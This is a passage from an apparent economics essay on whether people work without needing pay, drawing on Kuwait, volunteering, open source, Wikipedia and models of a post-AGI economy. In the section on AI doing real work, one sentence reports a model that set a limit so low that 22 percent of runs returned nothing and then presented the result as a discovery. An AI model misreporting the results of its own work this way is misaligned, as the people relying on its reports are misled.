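The Times Kuwait counts 493,400 citizens in the workforce and about 490,000 who are over 15 and outside it, so roughly half of adult citizens work. The share in Alaska has averaged about two-thirds since the 1970s. A group as large as the 490,000 must include many students, homemakers and people who retired early, although the newspaper calls them elderly. GLMM's figures for Kuwait show 259,000 women and 191,000 men with jobs, although people often cite low employment among Gulf women as evidence that oil money discourages work.

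A public job can distribute income without requiring much output. Suppose a government wants to give a citizen $3,000 a month from its oil revenue. It can send the money, or it can hire them at that salary to process permits. If the office already has enough staff, the new employee adds almost nothing to its output. A private company would lose money on such a hire, but the government can cover the salary with oil revenue. As in a kibbutz with equal pay, the employee has to turn up but earns no more by working hard.

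These salaries also keep citizens out of private companies. An employer would have to offer our permit clerk more than $3,000, while a foreigner might do the same work for $800. In 2026 the IMF advised Kuwait to reduce the large gap between public and private pay, link public pay to performance and limit hiring. BloombergQuint's opinion column *Want to Reduce Gulf Arab Reliance on Oil* calls the public jobs "usually unproductive", though that can't be true of every teacher and nurse on the public payroll.

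Kuwaitis may simply prefer the employer that pays more, so the small number in private companies doesn't show that unearned income has made them idle. Most of the half who work would lose their income if they quit, which means Kuwait can't tell us whether people stay productive when they have no need to. It does show that a state can share out resource wealth and still keep hundreds of thousands of citizens in regular jobs. Some of those jobs can produce little because foreigners do most of the work.

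### The Gulf as a model for life with AI

Some writers treat the Gulf as a preview of an economy in which AI produces most of the income. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AGI to oil. Both require a lot of capital, and a few companies and states are likely to control them. A government funded by AI revenue would not depend on its people's work or taxes, so it would have less reason to invest in them.

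Kuwait's government shares its wealth generously with its citizens, so they are not an obvious example of neglect, although it shares much less with the foreigners who make up most of the workforce. One reply to Drago and Laine is that AI could make a good standard of living so cheap that even a government with little need for its people would provide it, but the government would still have to want to. Mostafavi Dehzooei cites the objection that Gulf payments are not direct cash transfers, because the money goes to the state first and rulers hand it out in ways that strengthen their power.

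ICWA's *Kuwait: a model for a world without work?* also questions whether AI will take over the work, arguing that models deteriorate when they train on text that other models wrote. Experiments that repeat this process several times do show deterioration, but AI developers can select and filter their data, and their models have continued to improve.

A larger problem with the comparison is that Gulf citizens live off other people's labor as well as oil. Kuwait can recruit cooks, builders and engineers from poorer countries, but the world as a whole can't. Until machines can do those jobs, a population that stopped working would have to go without what those workers produce.

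The Gulf states may try an AI-funded income. Consultants interviewed by Fast Company Middle East say that governments in the region own about $4.8 trillion in sovereign wealth funds, including stakes in AI companies and data centers, so they would depend less than other countries on taxing private AI profits. A 4 percent return on those funds would be $192 billion a year, or about $7,000 for each of the region's roughly 28 million citizens. That is more than Alaska pays but much less than a Kuwaiti government salary.

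## Work done without pay

Volunteers produce things for other people without pay, unlike people in some public jobs in the Gulf, who are paid but produce little. In the earlier model, b is whatever volunteers get from an hour of work instead of a wage.

### How much people volunteer

UN Volunteers (2025), the United Nations agency for volunteering, estimates that 34.5 percent of people aged 15 or over, or about 2.1 billion, volunteer in any four-week period. The estimate covers any unpaid activity that people choose to do and produces goods or services for others. Helping someone directly is more common (25 percent) than volunteering through an organization (11.7 percent).

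Africa has the highest rate of volunteering, at 58.5 percent, compared with about 24 percent in Europe and Central Asia. People in poorer countries may help each other more because they can't buy help or get it from the state. Part of the gap arises because some countries' surveys cover informal help more thoroughly than others. Only 64 of 193 countries have measured volunteering since 2008, and a statistical model estimates the rates for the rest. The agency's previous estimate, from 2022, was 14.9 percent, and the agency attributes the increase to better measurement.

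These rates count someone who waters a neighbor's plants once a month the same as someone who runs a food bank. American surveys also measure hours. AmeriCorps' *Volunteering and Civic Life in America* (2024) reports that 28 percent of Americans aged 16 or over volunteered through an organization in the year to September 2023. These volunteers gave 4.99 billion hours in total, and half of them gave 24 hours or more each. About 54 percent of Americans helped their neighbors informally. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey* (2026) reports that data from the next wave came out on December 1, 2026.

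Almost five billion hours a year comes to only a little over 20 minutes a week per person. That is equivalent to about 2.5 million full-time jobs, in a country where some 160 million people work for pay. The average volunteer gave 70 hours in 2023, down from 96.5 in 2017 (U.S. Census Bureau, 2024).

These totals leave out informal help. They also leave out cooking, cleaning and childcare at home, which take far more hours than volunteering. But people do that work mainly for their own households, so it is weaker evidence that they would produce anything for strangers.

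### Who volunteers

In the United States, people without jobs volunteer somewhat less than people with jobs, which suggests that lack of time is not the main obstacle to volunteering. The figures below come from Infoplease's *Volunteers by Selected Characteristics, 2005*, which reproduces official data.

| Americans in 2005 | Share who volunteered | Median hours a year per volunteer |
|---|---|---|
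| Working full time | 29.8% | 45 |
| Working part time | 38.2% | 51 |
| Unemployed | 26.4% | 42 |
| Not in the labor force | 24.4% | 62 |
| Aged 65 or over | 24.8% | 96 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2014) found the same order in 2013, with part-time workers at 31.7 percent and people outside the labor force at 21.9 percent.

Newer English figures also show that people in good jobs are the most likely to volunteer through organizations. In the *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026), 23 percent of people in higher managerial and professional occupations did so at least once a month, compared with 12 percent of people in routine and manual jobs and 14 percent of those who had never worked or were long-term unemployed. The share was 24 percent in the least deprived areas and 13 percent in the most deprived.

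About 27 percent of the English group without work informally helped someone other than a relative at least once a month, a higher share than in any occupational group. Rich and poor areas had the same rate, 26 percent. So studies that count only organized volunteering understate how much people without jobs help others.

Parents have less free time than most adults, but in undated figures from AmeriCorps, 30 percent of Americans with a child under 18 volunteered through an organization, compared with 21 percent of those with no child at home. Schools and sports teams ask parents to help, and many parents want the team to exist. In 2023, 40 percent of American workers said their workplace had encouraged them to volunteer or give to charity. Someone who loses a job gains free time but loses contact with people who might ask for help.

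Education matters even more. In the same figures, 42 percent of people with a graduate degree volunteered, compared with 13.5 percent of those who stopped after high school. Educated people may have skills that organizations want, or jobs with flexible hours. They may also know more people who volunteer.

### Would people with more free time volunteer more?

Retirees probably offer the best evidence, because most have stopped working for good and live on income that doesn't depend on work. In England, 25 percent of people aged 65 to 74 volunteer through an organization every month, compared with 12 percent of those aged 25 to 34. In the United States, older people are not especially likely to volunteer, but those who do give more time. AARP's *Older Adult Volunteers* reports that Americans aged 50 or over contribute more than half of all volunteer hours.

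A rough calculation from the 2005 table suggests that retirees give little of their extra time to organized volunteering. Multiplying the share who volunteered by the median hours gives about 24 hours a year for each person aged 65 or over and 13 for each full-time worker. The difference is about 10 hours, whereas a full-time job takes about 2,000. Medians understate the average because a few volunteers give a great deal of time, but even if the true difference were five times as large, it would be less than 3 percent of the time freed from work.

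Many retirees are in poor health, and some look after grandchildren or a sick spouse, which these surveys don't count. A healthy 35-year-old with an unearned income might do more unpaid work. But the participants in the three-year cash trial in Texas and Illinois were younger adults, and they spent most of their extra time on leisure.

Unemployed people are a poorer guide because, although they have free time, they are short of money and may need to spend their days looking for work. Changes over time also complicate the comparison between people with and without jobs. The researcher Nathan Dietz told Fortune (2015) that the American volunteering rate tends to track the unemployment rate. From 2009, as the economy recovered, the share of employed people who volunteered fell by more than 7 percent, while the share of unemployed people who did rose by almost 5 percent. Workers may have been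 busier or seen less need for their help than during the recession.

In England, 51 percent of people say work commitments keep them from volunteering, according to Civil Society's *Volunteering rates increase but still failing to meet pre-pandemic levels* (2026), though work is also the most socially acceptable excuse. People with more free time would probably volunteer somewhat more, but the experience of retirees suggests they would spend most of the extra time on other things.

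### Producing things with unpaid workers

Total hours can be a misleading measure of what volunteers produce. Fairly small groups of people maintain Wikipedia and much of the world's open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and reuse for free. Both are among the most widely used products in the world. In *Coase's Penguin* (2002), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler called this way of working peer production, in which contributors choose their own tasks rather than responding to managers or prices.

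In a typical open-source project, anyone can propose a change to the code by submitting a pull request. A programmer who runs into a bug, for example, can write a fix and submit it. One of the maintainers, the few people responsible for the project, then accepts the fix, asks for changes or turns it down.

On Wikipedia, an edit usually appears at once, and other editors check it afterward and can undo it with a click. Software has long helped them. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker studied four periods in 2011 when a program that removes vandalism from the English Wikipedia was down. Bad edits then lasted almost twice as long, though human editors eventually caught them.

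Free riding does much less damage to Wikipedia than to a kibbutz. If most members of a kibbutz stopped working, it would soon run short of food. But a million people can read a Wikipedia article without using it up, so a few writers can supply everyone else. Sorin Matei and Brian Britt, in *Structural Differentiation in Social Media* (2017), attribute about 77 percent of what people wrote on Wikipedia in its first decade to 1 percent of the editors.

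This is encouraging for anything people can copy, because a society could have plenty of software and encyclopedias even if hardly anyone volunteered to make them. It doesn't help with nursing or repairing roofs, where serving more people takes more work.

### The value of open source

*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates what widely used open-source software is worth. According to the abstract, which the programmer Willison (2024) quotes, writing all of it once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses it had to write its own copy, the cost would be $8.8 trillion.

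Suppose a program would cost $100,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it. The first method values it at $100,000, the cost of writing it once, and the second at $200 million, the cost if each company had to write its own. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* puts the larger estimate at $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The figure depends heavily on whether companies would pay programmers Indian or American wages.

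The larger figure exaggerates what the economy would lose without open source. Without it, someone would write each program once and sell it to other companies, as Microsoft does with Windows, rather than every company writing its own. The smaller figure better measures the work involved. It is about one-fortieth of the $167 billion at which AmeriCorps values a year of American volunteering. Because copies are free, even this relatively small amount of work can serve many users.

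Most of the value also comes from very few people. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou attribute 96 percent of the larger figure to 5 percent of the developers, or about 3,000 people according to heise online's *Harvard study*. A group that small can apparently write much of the free software that companies depend on, though it could not feed and house a country.

### Who gets paid to write it

Many of these developers are paid. The *2020 FOSS Contributor Survey*, by Frank Nagle, David Wheeler and colleagues, covered nearly 1,200 contributors to free and open-source software. About 75 percent had full-time jobs, and just over half were paid specifically to work on open source. The Linux Foundation's 2017 report on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers, found that paid developers did well over 80 percent of the work. Companies such as Intel and Red Hat pay for this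 work because they want Linux to run well on their products.

Volunteers are more common among the people who maintain smaller projects. In a 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by the software company Tidelift, 60 percent said they were unpaid. About 60 percent had quit or considered quitting, and burnout was a common reason. Tidelift sold companies support for open-source software and shared the revenue with maintainers, so it had an interest in publicizing the problem. But maintaining a popular project for free could be tiring, since even people who enjoy writing a program probably don't enjoy answering the same complaint over and over.

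Contributors neglect the dull parts of the work most. Those in the 2020 survey spent only about 2 percent of their time on security, and most did not want to spend more. In 2014, researchers found a serious flaw, known as Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites used for encryption. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Companies that relied on OpenSSL then began to fund it.

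In a more recent case, an attacker exploited an overworked volunteer. XZ Utils, a file-compression tool included in most versions of Linux, had a single maintainer, who had written publicly about his mental health problems and lack of time. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping him and gaining his trust, then in 2024 secretly added code that could have given intruders access to a vast number of computers. A Microsoft engineer discovered it after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

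Wikipedia has gaps for a similar reason. Its editors write about what interests them, which is often not what readers look up. In *Misalignment Between Supply and Demand of Quality Content in Peer Production Communities* (2015), Morten Warncke-Wang and colleagues compared the quality of articles in four languages with how many people read them, and found large mismatches in all four.

### Awards and recognition

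Since money can't explain why people edit Wikipedia, researchers have tested whether recognition does. *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (2012), by Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt, studied barnstars, pictures of a star that Wikipedia editors sometimes post on each other's pages as thanks. The researchers took 200 editors from the most active 1 percent who had never received a barnstar, and gave one to half of them at random. Over the next 90 days, those editors were about 60 percent more productive than the others.

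This is a remarkable effect for a picture of a star, which costs nothing, but it comes from a small sample of editors who were already devoted to Wikipedia. In a later experiment, Restivo and van de Rijt found no similar gain among less active editors.

For *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), Jana Gallus studied about 4,000 newcomers to the German Wikipedia who had made a few useful edits, and chose at random which of them would receive a small award from the community. The award made recipients about 20 percent more likely to edit again the following month, and some of the effect lasted for a year.

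Most of these newcomers used pseudonyms, so the award could hardly help them get a job. This is good evidence that people will do more unpaid work when somebody notices it. Neighbors' opinions also encouraged work in the kibbutz, but members couldn't avoid those opinions as easily as Wikipedia editors can. The Wikipedia experiments show that approval can encourage work even among strangers, at least for people who have already chosen to take part.

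### Can money reduce willing effort?

If people work partly for approval or out of duty, paying them could make the work feel like an ordinary transaction and reduce their effort. Economists call this crowding out. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested the idea in Israel for *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They sent 180 high-school students door to door in pairs to collect for charity. Some pairs only heard a speech about the importance of the work. Others were also promised a payment equal to a share of what they collected, which came from the researchers' own funds.

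| Students' pay | Average collected per pair |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 239 shekels |
| 1 percent of the donations | 154 shekels |
| 10 percent of the donations | 219 shekels |

A tiny payment reduced the students' effort by about a third, and a larger one restored most of the lost effort. In a second experiment, university students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. They got 28 right on average with no payment per answer, 23 when each correct answer earned a tenth of a shekel, and about 34 when it earned one shekel or three. So a payment can be small enough to insult people and reduce their effort, but a decent one may well increase it.

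The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim analyzed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives for *Will There Be Blood?* (2012). Drives that offered a gift, such as a T-shirt or a coupon, attracted 15 to 20 percent more donors, and more valuable gifts attracted more people. The share of donors whose blood the Red Cross could not accept did not rise. But many of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive without a gift, so total donations grew by less.

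For *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the three economists then offered randomly chosen past donors gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. The cards increased donations, and larger cards increased them more. After the offer ended, donors were no less willing to give than before. In a 2013 article in *Science*, the economists reviewed field studies of 19 rewards, of which 18 had increased donations and one had made no difference.

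Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson found a different result in Sweden (*Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, 2008). They offered people about $7 to take the health examination needed to become a donor. The offer cut the share of women who agreed by almost half but had no clear effect on men. When participants could give the money to charity, the drop among women disappeared.

Overall, the evidence suggests that small cash payments sometimes reduce the effort people give willingly, while useful rewards usually increase it. Gifts may avoid this reduction because they look like thanks instead of a wage. Abolishing wages is therefore unlikely to release much willing effort that pay had been suppressing.

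Even when payment reduces voluntary effort, removing the payment may not restore it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centers, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, presumably because parents felt they were paying for the extra time. When the centers dropped the fine, parents kept arriving late.

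### Working for nothing in a refugee camp

Volunteers choose to work without pay, so their behavior can't show how much an ordinary person values work. The experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh comes closer, because Hussam and colleagues chose at random who got a job. Three days a week, the employed refugees walked around their part of the camp four times and recorded what 15 neighbors were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. Another group received the same money without the job.

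After eight weeks, the job had raised an index of mental and social well-being by 0.21 units compared with the control group. The money alone had raised it by 0.06, an increase that could be due to chance. The job reduced the share of refugees with signs of depression by 10 percentage points. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, whose results they had little reason to fake.

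Hussam and colleagues then offered the workers a surprise extra week and asked the lowest wage each would accept. About 70 percent would work for nothing. This group then chose between the unpaid work and 200 taka (about $2.50) for answering a short survey. Most still chose to work, so about 55 percent of all the workers preferred the unpaid job to money roughly equal to their savings. (The paper's abstract gives 66 percent, but its detailed results imply 55.) The choice had real consequences, so it is better evidence than a survey about a hypothetical job.

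The researchers told everyone that no further work would follow, but some of the refugees may have hoped that working for free would lead to another job. To test whether this hope affected well-being, the researchers gave a random half of the sample certificates of participation that they could show to future employers. Well-being improved no more among workers with certificates than among those without.

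The benefit seems to have come partly from what men thought their families needed from them. Men with the job ranked their value to their family higher than the control group did, while men who received only money ranked it lower. Women ranked theirs higher in both cases. Having company and a routine seems to have mattered less. The job led to only about half an extra conversation a day, and giving some workers, chosen at random, a calendar of future workdays made no difference to their well-being.

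In the model, people work without pay if b is greater than the value of the free time they give up. The refugees had a lot of free time and little to do with it. The law barred them from formal employment, and only 11 percent had worked in the previous month. They gave up little of value by doing seven and a half hours of light work a week, so even a small b would have been enough. They had also agreed in advance to take part in a study that might involve work.

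The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a few hours of work can be worth more to idle people than the money they could get instead. It doesn't show that they would work 40 hours a week without pay, or that someone with money, freedom and a good library would make the same choice. They may also have valued the job because few people in the camp had one.

### What happened when AI could do the same work

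Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, provided an early test of what happens to volunteers when a machine can help instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16 percent relative to these sites. Users rated the remaining posts about as highly as before, so the lost posts were not just the worst ones.

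People answer questions on Stack Overflow without pay. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that the number of answers fell by 22 percent after ChatGPT's release, from about 544,000 to 425,000. This comparison has no control group, so part of the drop may have other causes.

The decline continued and changed what people asked. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of a sample of questions from 2020 to 2025.

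| Difficulty | Average share before ChatGPT | Share three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% |

These are shares, so the number of advanced questions could have fallen even as their share rose. If the total fell by 80 percent, the number of advanced questions would still drop by more than a quarter. Easy questions fell most steeply on popular topics, where AI models had the most examples to learn from.

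This evidence doesn't show that volunteers became less willing to help. People stopped posting questions because they could get an answer from ChatGPT in seconds, which left volunteers with fewer to answer. Han and colleagues also point to research that found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people go more for conversation. AI therefore seems to have replaced volunteers' answers much more easily than their company.

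Wikipedia held up better at first. Neal Reeves, Wenjie Yin and Elena Simperl, in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), found no fall in edits or in the number of editors across 12 languages. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Liang Lyu and colleagues found that, among new and popular articles, editing and readership declined more for those that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent in a year. It worried that fewer visitors would mean fewer new volunteers, since nearly all editors start out as readers.

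Editors also write for readers, and when an AI model draws on an article, its author sees no sign that anyone has read it. It is unclear whether this discourages editors. Those who received barnstars worked harder because other editors recognized their work, and that recognition doesn't depend on how many people visit the site.

AI made open-source contributions so easy to produce that maintainers received too many. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) studied 294 widely used projects and found that pull requests increased after 2025, while maintainers accepted a smaller share of them and projects resolved a smaller share of reported problems. The change was sharpest among people who contributed only once. Someone can now ask an AI model for a fix and submit it within minutes, but a maintainer may need an hour to find out that it doesn't work.

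Some open-source projects now ban AI-generated contributions, and others require people to disclose them, according to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026). A few have stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders, which makes them much less open. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying cash rewards for reports of security flaws because the money was attracting too many worthless AI-generated reports.

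AI could also take over some of the checking. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) describes earlier research in which simpler review programs helped projects accept more pull requests but reduced communication between maintainers and contributors. That would suit a maintainer who wants fewer messages but would be a loss for a contributor who values working with other people.

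The flood of bad contributions may be temporary, because AI models have improved quickly. Better models can write changes that need little correction, which maintainers might welcome. But volunteers on Stack Overflow lost the easy questions first, and programmers may likewise find that AI has already fixed the small bugs beginners used to learn from. So far, AI has reduced demand for some unpaid work and added to the reviewing that many maintainers already found tiring.

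### Who supports the volunteers

Most volunteers can afford to work without pay because they or someone close to them has another income. Three-quarters of the open-source contributors in the 2020 survey had full-time jobs. Retirees live on pensions and savings, which shows that unearned income can support volunteers just as wages can. But retirees still buy food that paid workers grow and deliver. Volunteering adds to an economy that already meets people's basic needs, and nobody has seen volunteering meet those needs by itself.

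People also do some unpaid work to improve their future pay. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), argue that programmers contribute partly to show employers what they can do. That motive would disappear if employers stopped hiring people. But career hopes can't be the whole explanation, because the German newcomers who responded to an award used pseudonyms and so had little to gain from employers.

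Volunteers choose their tasks. They write software they want to use and coach teams their children play in. As a result, they neglect some security work and leave some articles on popular subjects thin.

Still, some volunteers take on dangerous or unpleasant jobs. According to the National Fire Protection Association, about 65 percent of American firefighters in 2020 were volunteers, mostly in small towns. They train regularly and get up in the middle of the night to help strangers. They are also well respected, and a town without them might have no fire service. But their number fell from roughly 898,000 in 1984 to 677,000 in 2020, while emergency calls more than tripled. Towns that can't find enough volunteers often hire additional firefighters.

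## Applying the evidence to an economy run by machines

In a post-AGI economy, a town short of volunteer firefighters could buy robots, and a neighbor who didn't respond to a fire would endanger nobody. In nearly all the studies so far, people depended on other people's work. How far the findings apply to such an economy therefore depends a lot on how much human work is still necessary.

### What AI can do in late 2026

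AI cannot yet run an economy, but it is taking on paid work quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best model succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November.

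Models do worse when they have to meet an employer's full standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, a model set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as a discovery about AI. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model could usually do it in one try. In a later round with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for employees.

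Both tests cover only work that people do on a computer. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, doubts that machines will do most in-person jobs cheaply enough to replace people in the medium run. The economy still depends on people for now, and some demand for their work remains even online. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelancing platform Upwork, finds that clients are asking for different services and new combinations of skills.

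### How each kind of study compares

The last two rows of this table are guesses about economies that nobody has seen. The others describe the groups in the earlier sections.

| Setting | Unearned income | Reward for extra effort | Who is affected | Do others depend on the work? | Pay available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kibbutz with equal pay | An equal share for as long as members stay, but they must work | Almost none | The whole community | Yes | Often higher for skilled members |
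| Lottery winners | Small to very large, often a lump sum | The usual wage | One household | Yes | The usual wage |
| American and German cash trials | $12,000 or €14,400 a year for three years | The usual wage | A few people | Yes | The usual wage |
| Alaska | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year, with no planned end | The usual wage | Nearly everyone in the state | Yes | The usual wage |
| Kuwaiti citizens | Often a government salary, while oil money lasts | Little in many public jobs | Citizens, but not foreign workers | In some jobs | Usually less in private companies |
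| Volunteers | Their own wages, pension or family's income | No pay | People who choose to take part | Often | The usual wage |
| AGI, with some human work still essential | Depends on policy | High for scarce skills | Everyone | Yes, on some of it | High for scarce skills |
| Post-AGI economy, with no human work essential | Possibly large and permanent | No more than a machine would cost | Everyone | Hardly at all | Little more anywhere |

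No study comes close to the last row in every column. The biggest lottery winners had enough money to live on for 20 years, but their neighbors still went to work. In Alaska the neighbors got the money too, but it wasn't enough to live on. Kuwaitis receive more than Alaskans, but most have to turn up at an office to get it. Machines in these places could not do whatever work people stopped doing.

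### Which work an economy needs

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing. If the amount stayed fixed, its price would rise without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, moving goods, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging court cases as examples, and adds that academic economics may belong on the list.

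In the model, machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work. To see why, suppose machines produced all the electricity and people grew all the food. As computing power expanded, electricity would become more plentiful while the food supply stayed the same. At some point, using a little computing power to grow food would be worth more than using it to make more electricity. The same reasoning applies to any bottleneck that people try to keep for themselves, though they could keep working on it alongside the machines.

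This changes how people's work adds to output. In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work,

output = A · (Q + H)

Here Q is the machines' computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everything people do, and A is what one unit of computing power produces. People and machines no longer need each other to produce things, so their contributions add up. A worker earns the value of the computing power they save. If a unit produces $2 and an hour of bookkeeping would take 10 units, a bookkeeper earns $20 an hour. Employers would use machines if bookkeepers cost more than that, and would hire bookkeepers and use the computing power for something else if they cost less.

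People may continue to do all supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than a machine would cost. So a waiter might keep a familiar job for life without ever earning higher wages as the economy grows.

The next table shows what would happen if half of all people stopped working. The first row uses a common formula for an economy in which production requires both people and machines (output = Q^0.4 · L^0.6, where L is human work). The other two rows use Restrepo's formula.

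| Economy | Share of income from human work | Fall in output if half of people stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 60% | 34% |
| AGI, with machines doing 9 times as much as people | 10% | 5% |
| AGI, with machines doing 99 times as much | 1% | 0.5% |

This is why Restrepo concludes that in an AGI world "we would not be missed". But AGI could exist for years before that became true. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ calculations a second in 2023 and that one human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers had the capacity of 1,000 to 100,000 human brains, and that capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match 8 billion. The comparison is crude because AI doesn't have to imitate a brain to do a person's job and may need far less computing power. Still, output depends on how much computing power there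 is as well as on what AI can do with it.

The wage cap also assumes, debatably, that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it wasn't a person. They probably wouldn't, but people go to a concert or a tennis match partly to watch a person do something difficult. If no machine could replace the performer, the cap would not apply, and the performer's pay could rise as the audience got richer. Nobody knows how many people could make a living this way.

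### While some human work is still essential

The lottery and kibbutz findings apply fairly directly as long as people produce a large part of what everyone consumes. Suppose a household earns $50,000, pays 30 percent of it in tax and starts receiving $10,000 a year from the government. If it responded as the American lottery winners did, its earnings would fall by about $5,000, so the government would lose $1,500 in tax and the payment would cost $11,500 in total. Taxing machines' profits would avoid the larger losses that the basic income simulation found with taxes on wages, but the country would still lose the output from the work the household gave up.

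A small fall in work could also do a lot of damage if it happened among people whose tasks machines can't yet do. Restrepo considers a transition in which computing power is plentiful but AI learns some tasks later than others. People who can do the remaining tasks earn a large premium because those tasks limit how much the rest of the economy can produce. Wages jump up and down as AI learns one task after another, and a worker's pay falls suddenly when it learns the last one. If computing power is the scarcer resource, wages change gradually.

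Equal pay would be especially harmful during the first kind of transition. Kibbutzim lost their more educated members to better-paid jobs, and some young members chose science degrees only after their pay began to depend on their qualifications. In the American lottery data, the households with the highest incomes reduced their earnings the most per dollar won. If people with scarce skills are also well paid, a large unearned income for everyone might reduce the work the economy most needs, unless employers raised pay to keep them.

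High pay would attract new workers only if they expected it to last. Suppose a degree costs $100,000, including lost earnings, and raises pay by $20,000 a year, so that it pays for itself in five years. If there is a one in five chance each year that AI becomes able to do the job, the extra pay lasts about five years on average, and the student can expect at best to break even. Young kibbutz members could expect an engineering degree to be useful for decades. During a fast transition, paying people while they train might work better than promising them high salaries afterward, although none of the studies tested this.

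People doing essential jobs might also come to resent everyone else. The kibbutz member who complained of a "paradise for parasites" lived in a community where everyone was supposed to work. An electrician who is on call at night while the neighbors live on dividends would have more reason to complain. Extra pay would help, and the experiment with Indian factory workers suggests that the neighbors would accept the electrician's higher pay if they could see the reason for it.

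### When machines can do all the essential work

Once machines do all the bottleneck work and vastly outproduce people, output falls little when people work shorter hours. That removes the main economic objection to equal sharing, but also some of what kept people working under equal sharing.

Kibbutz members disapproved of shirkers because shirkers made everyone else poorer and left them with more work. If a machine would do the job anyway, neighbors have little reason to mind when someone doesn't work. Approval might survive automation better than disapproval. The Wikipedia editors who worked more after receiving a barnstar were responding to thanks, and people can still thank someone for a garden or a song that a machine could have made. But those editors had already chosen to take part. Recognition probably wouldn't draw in people who never wanted to take part, whereas gossip in the kibbutz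 dining hall sometimes got reluctant members to work.

The kibbutz brain drain also depended on well-paid jobs in the city. If talented people could earn little more in one place than another, they would have little financial reason to leave a country that shared equally, but owners of capital still would. Someone who receives $10 million a year from machines would keep $3 million more each year by moving from a country that taxes this income at 50 percent to one that taxes it at 20 percent. The kibbutz addressed this problem by not letting members who left take their share of the factory. Restrepo suggests that a country might treat computing power as a public resource, like land, which would work in a similar way. A data center is hard to move once built, though investors could build the next one elsewhere.

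Lottery winners probably worked more than people in this economy would, because their old jobs still paid the old wage. The person in the earlier worked example, who gets nothing from work except money, won't work for less than $15 an hour with $1,000 a week of unearned income, or less than $45 with $3,000 a week. If a machine could do the job for $10 an hour, no employer would offer either wage. Some of the biggest Massachusetts winners kept working, but we can't tell how many would have done so for a tenth of the pay.

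The Alaskan argument that spending creates jobs would weaken too. If a busier restaurant adds a robot instead of a cook, most of the money goes to the robot's owner. Spending would still create human jobs in supplementary work that people do more cheaply than machines or that customers want a person to do.

The kibbutz results suggest that fewer people might study science if it no longer paid. But in Restrepo's model, once AI can do all scientific work, the pace of discovery depends on computing power, not the number of scientists. The people who lost out would mainly be those who would have enjoyed knowing some physics. Many of them might learn it anyway, since kibbutz members finished high school even when it made no difference to their income.

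People could still produce things in an economy run by machines. When washing machines and vacuum cleaners took over much of the labor of running a home, Stevenson writes, many women at first gained no free time, because expectations rose to include cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965, American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week. People with machines to help them may similarly spend their days on gardens, parties and children's birthday cakes, to a higher standard than anyone needs. Large numbers of women later moved into paid jobs, an option far fewer people would have if machines had taken those jobs as well.

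### Would the money reach everyone?

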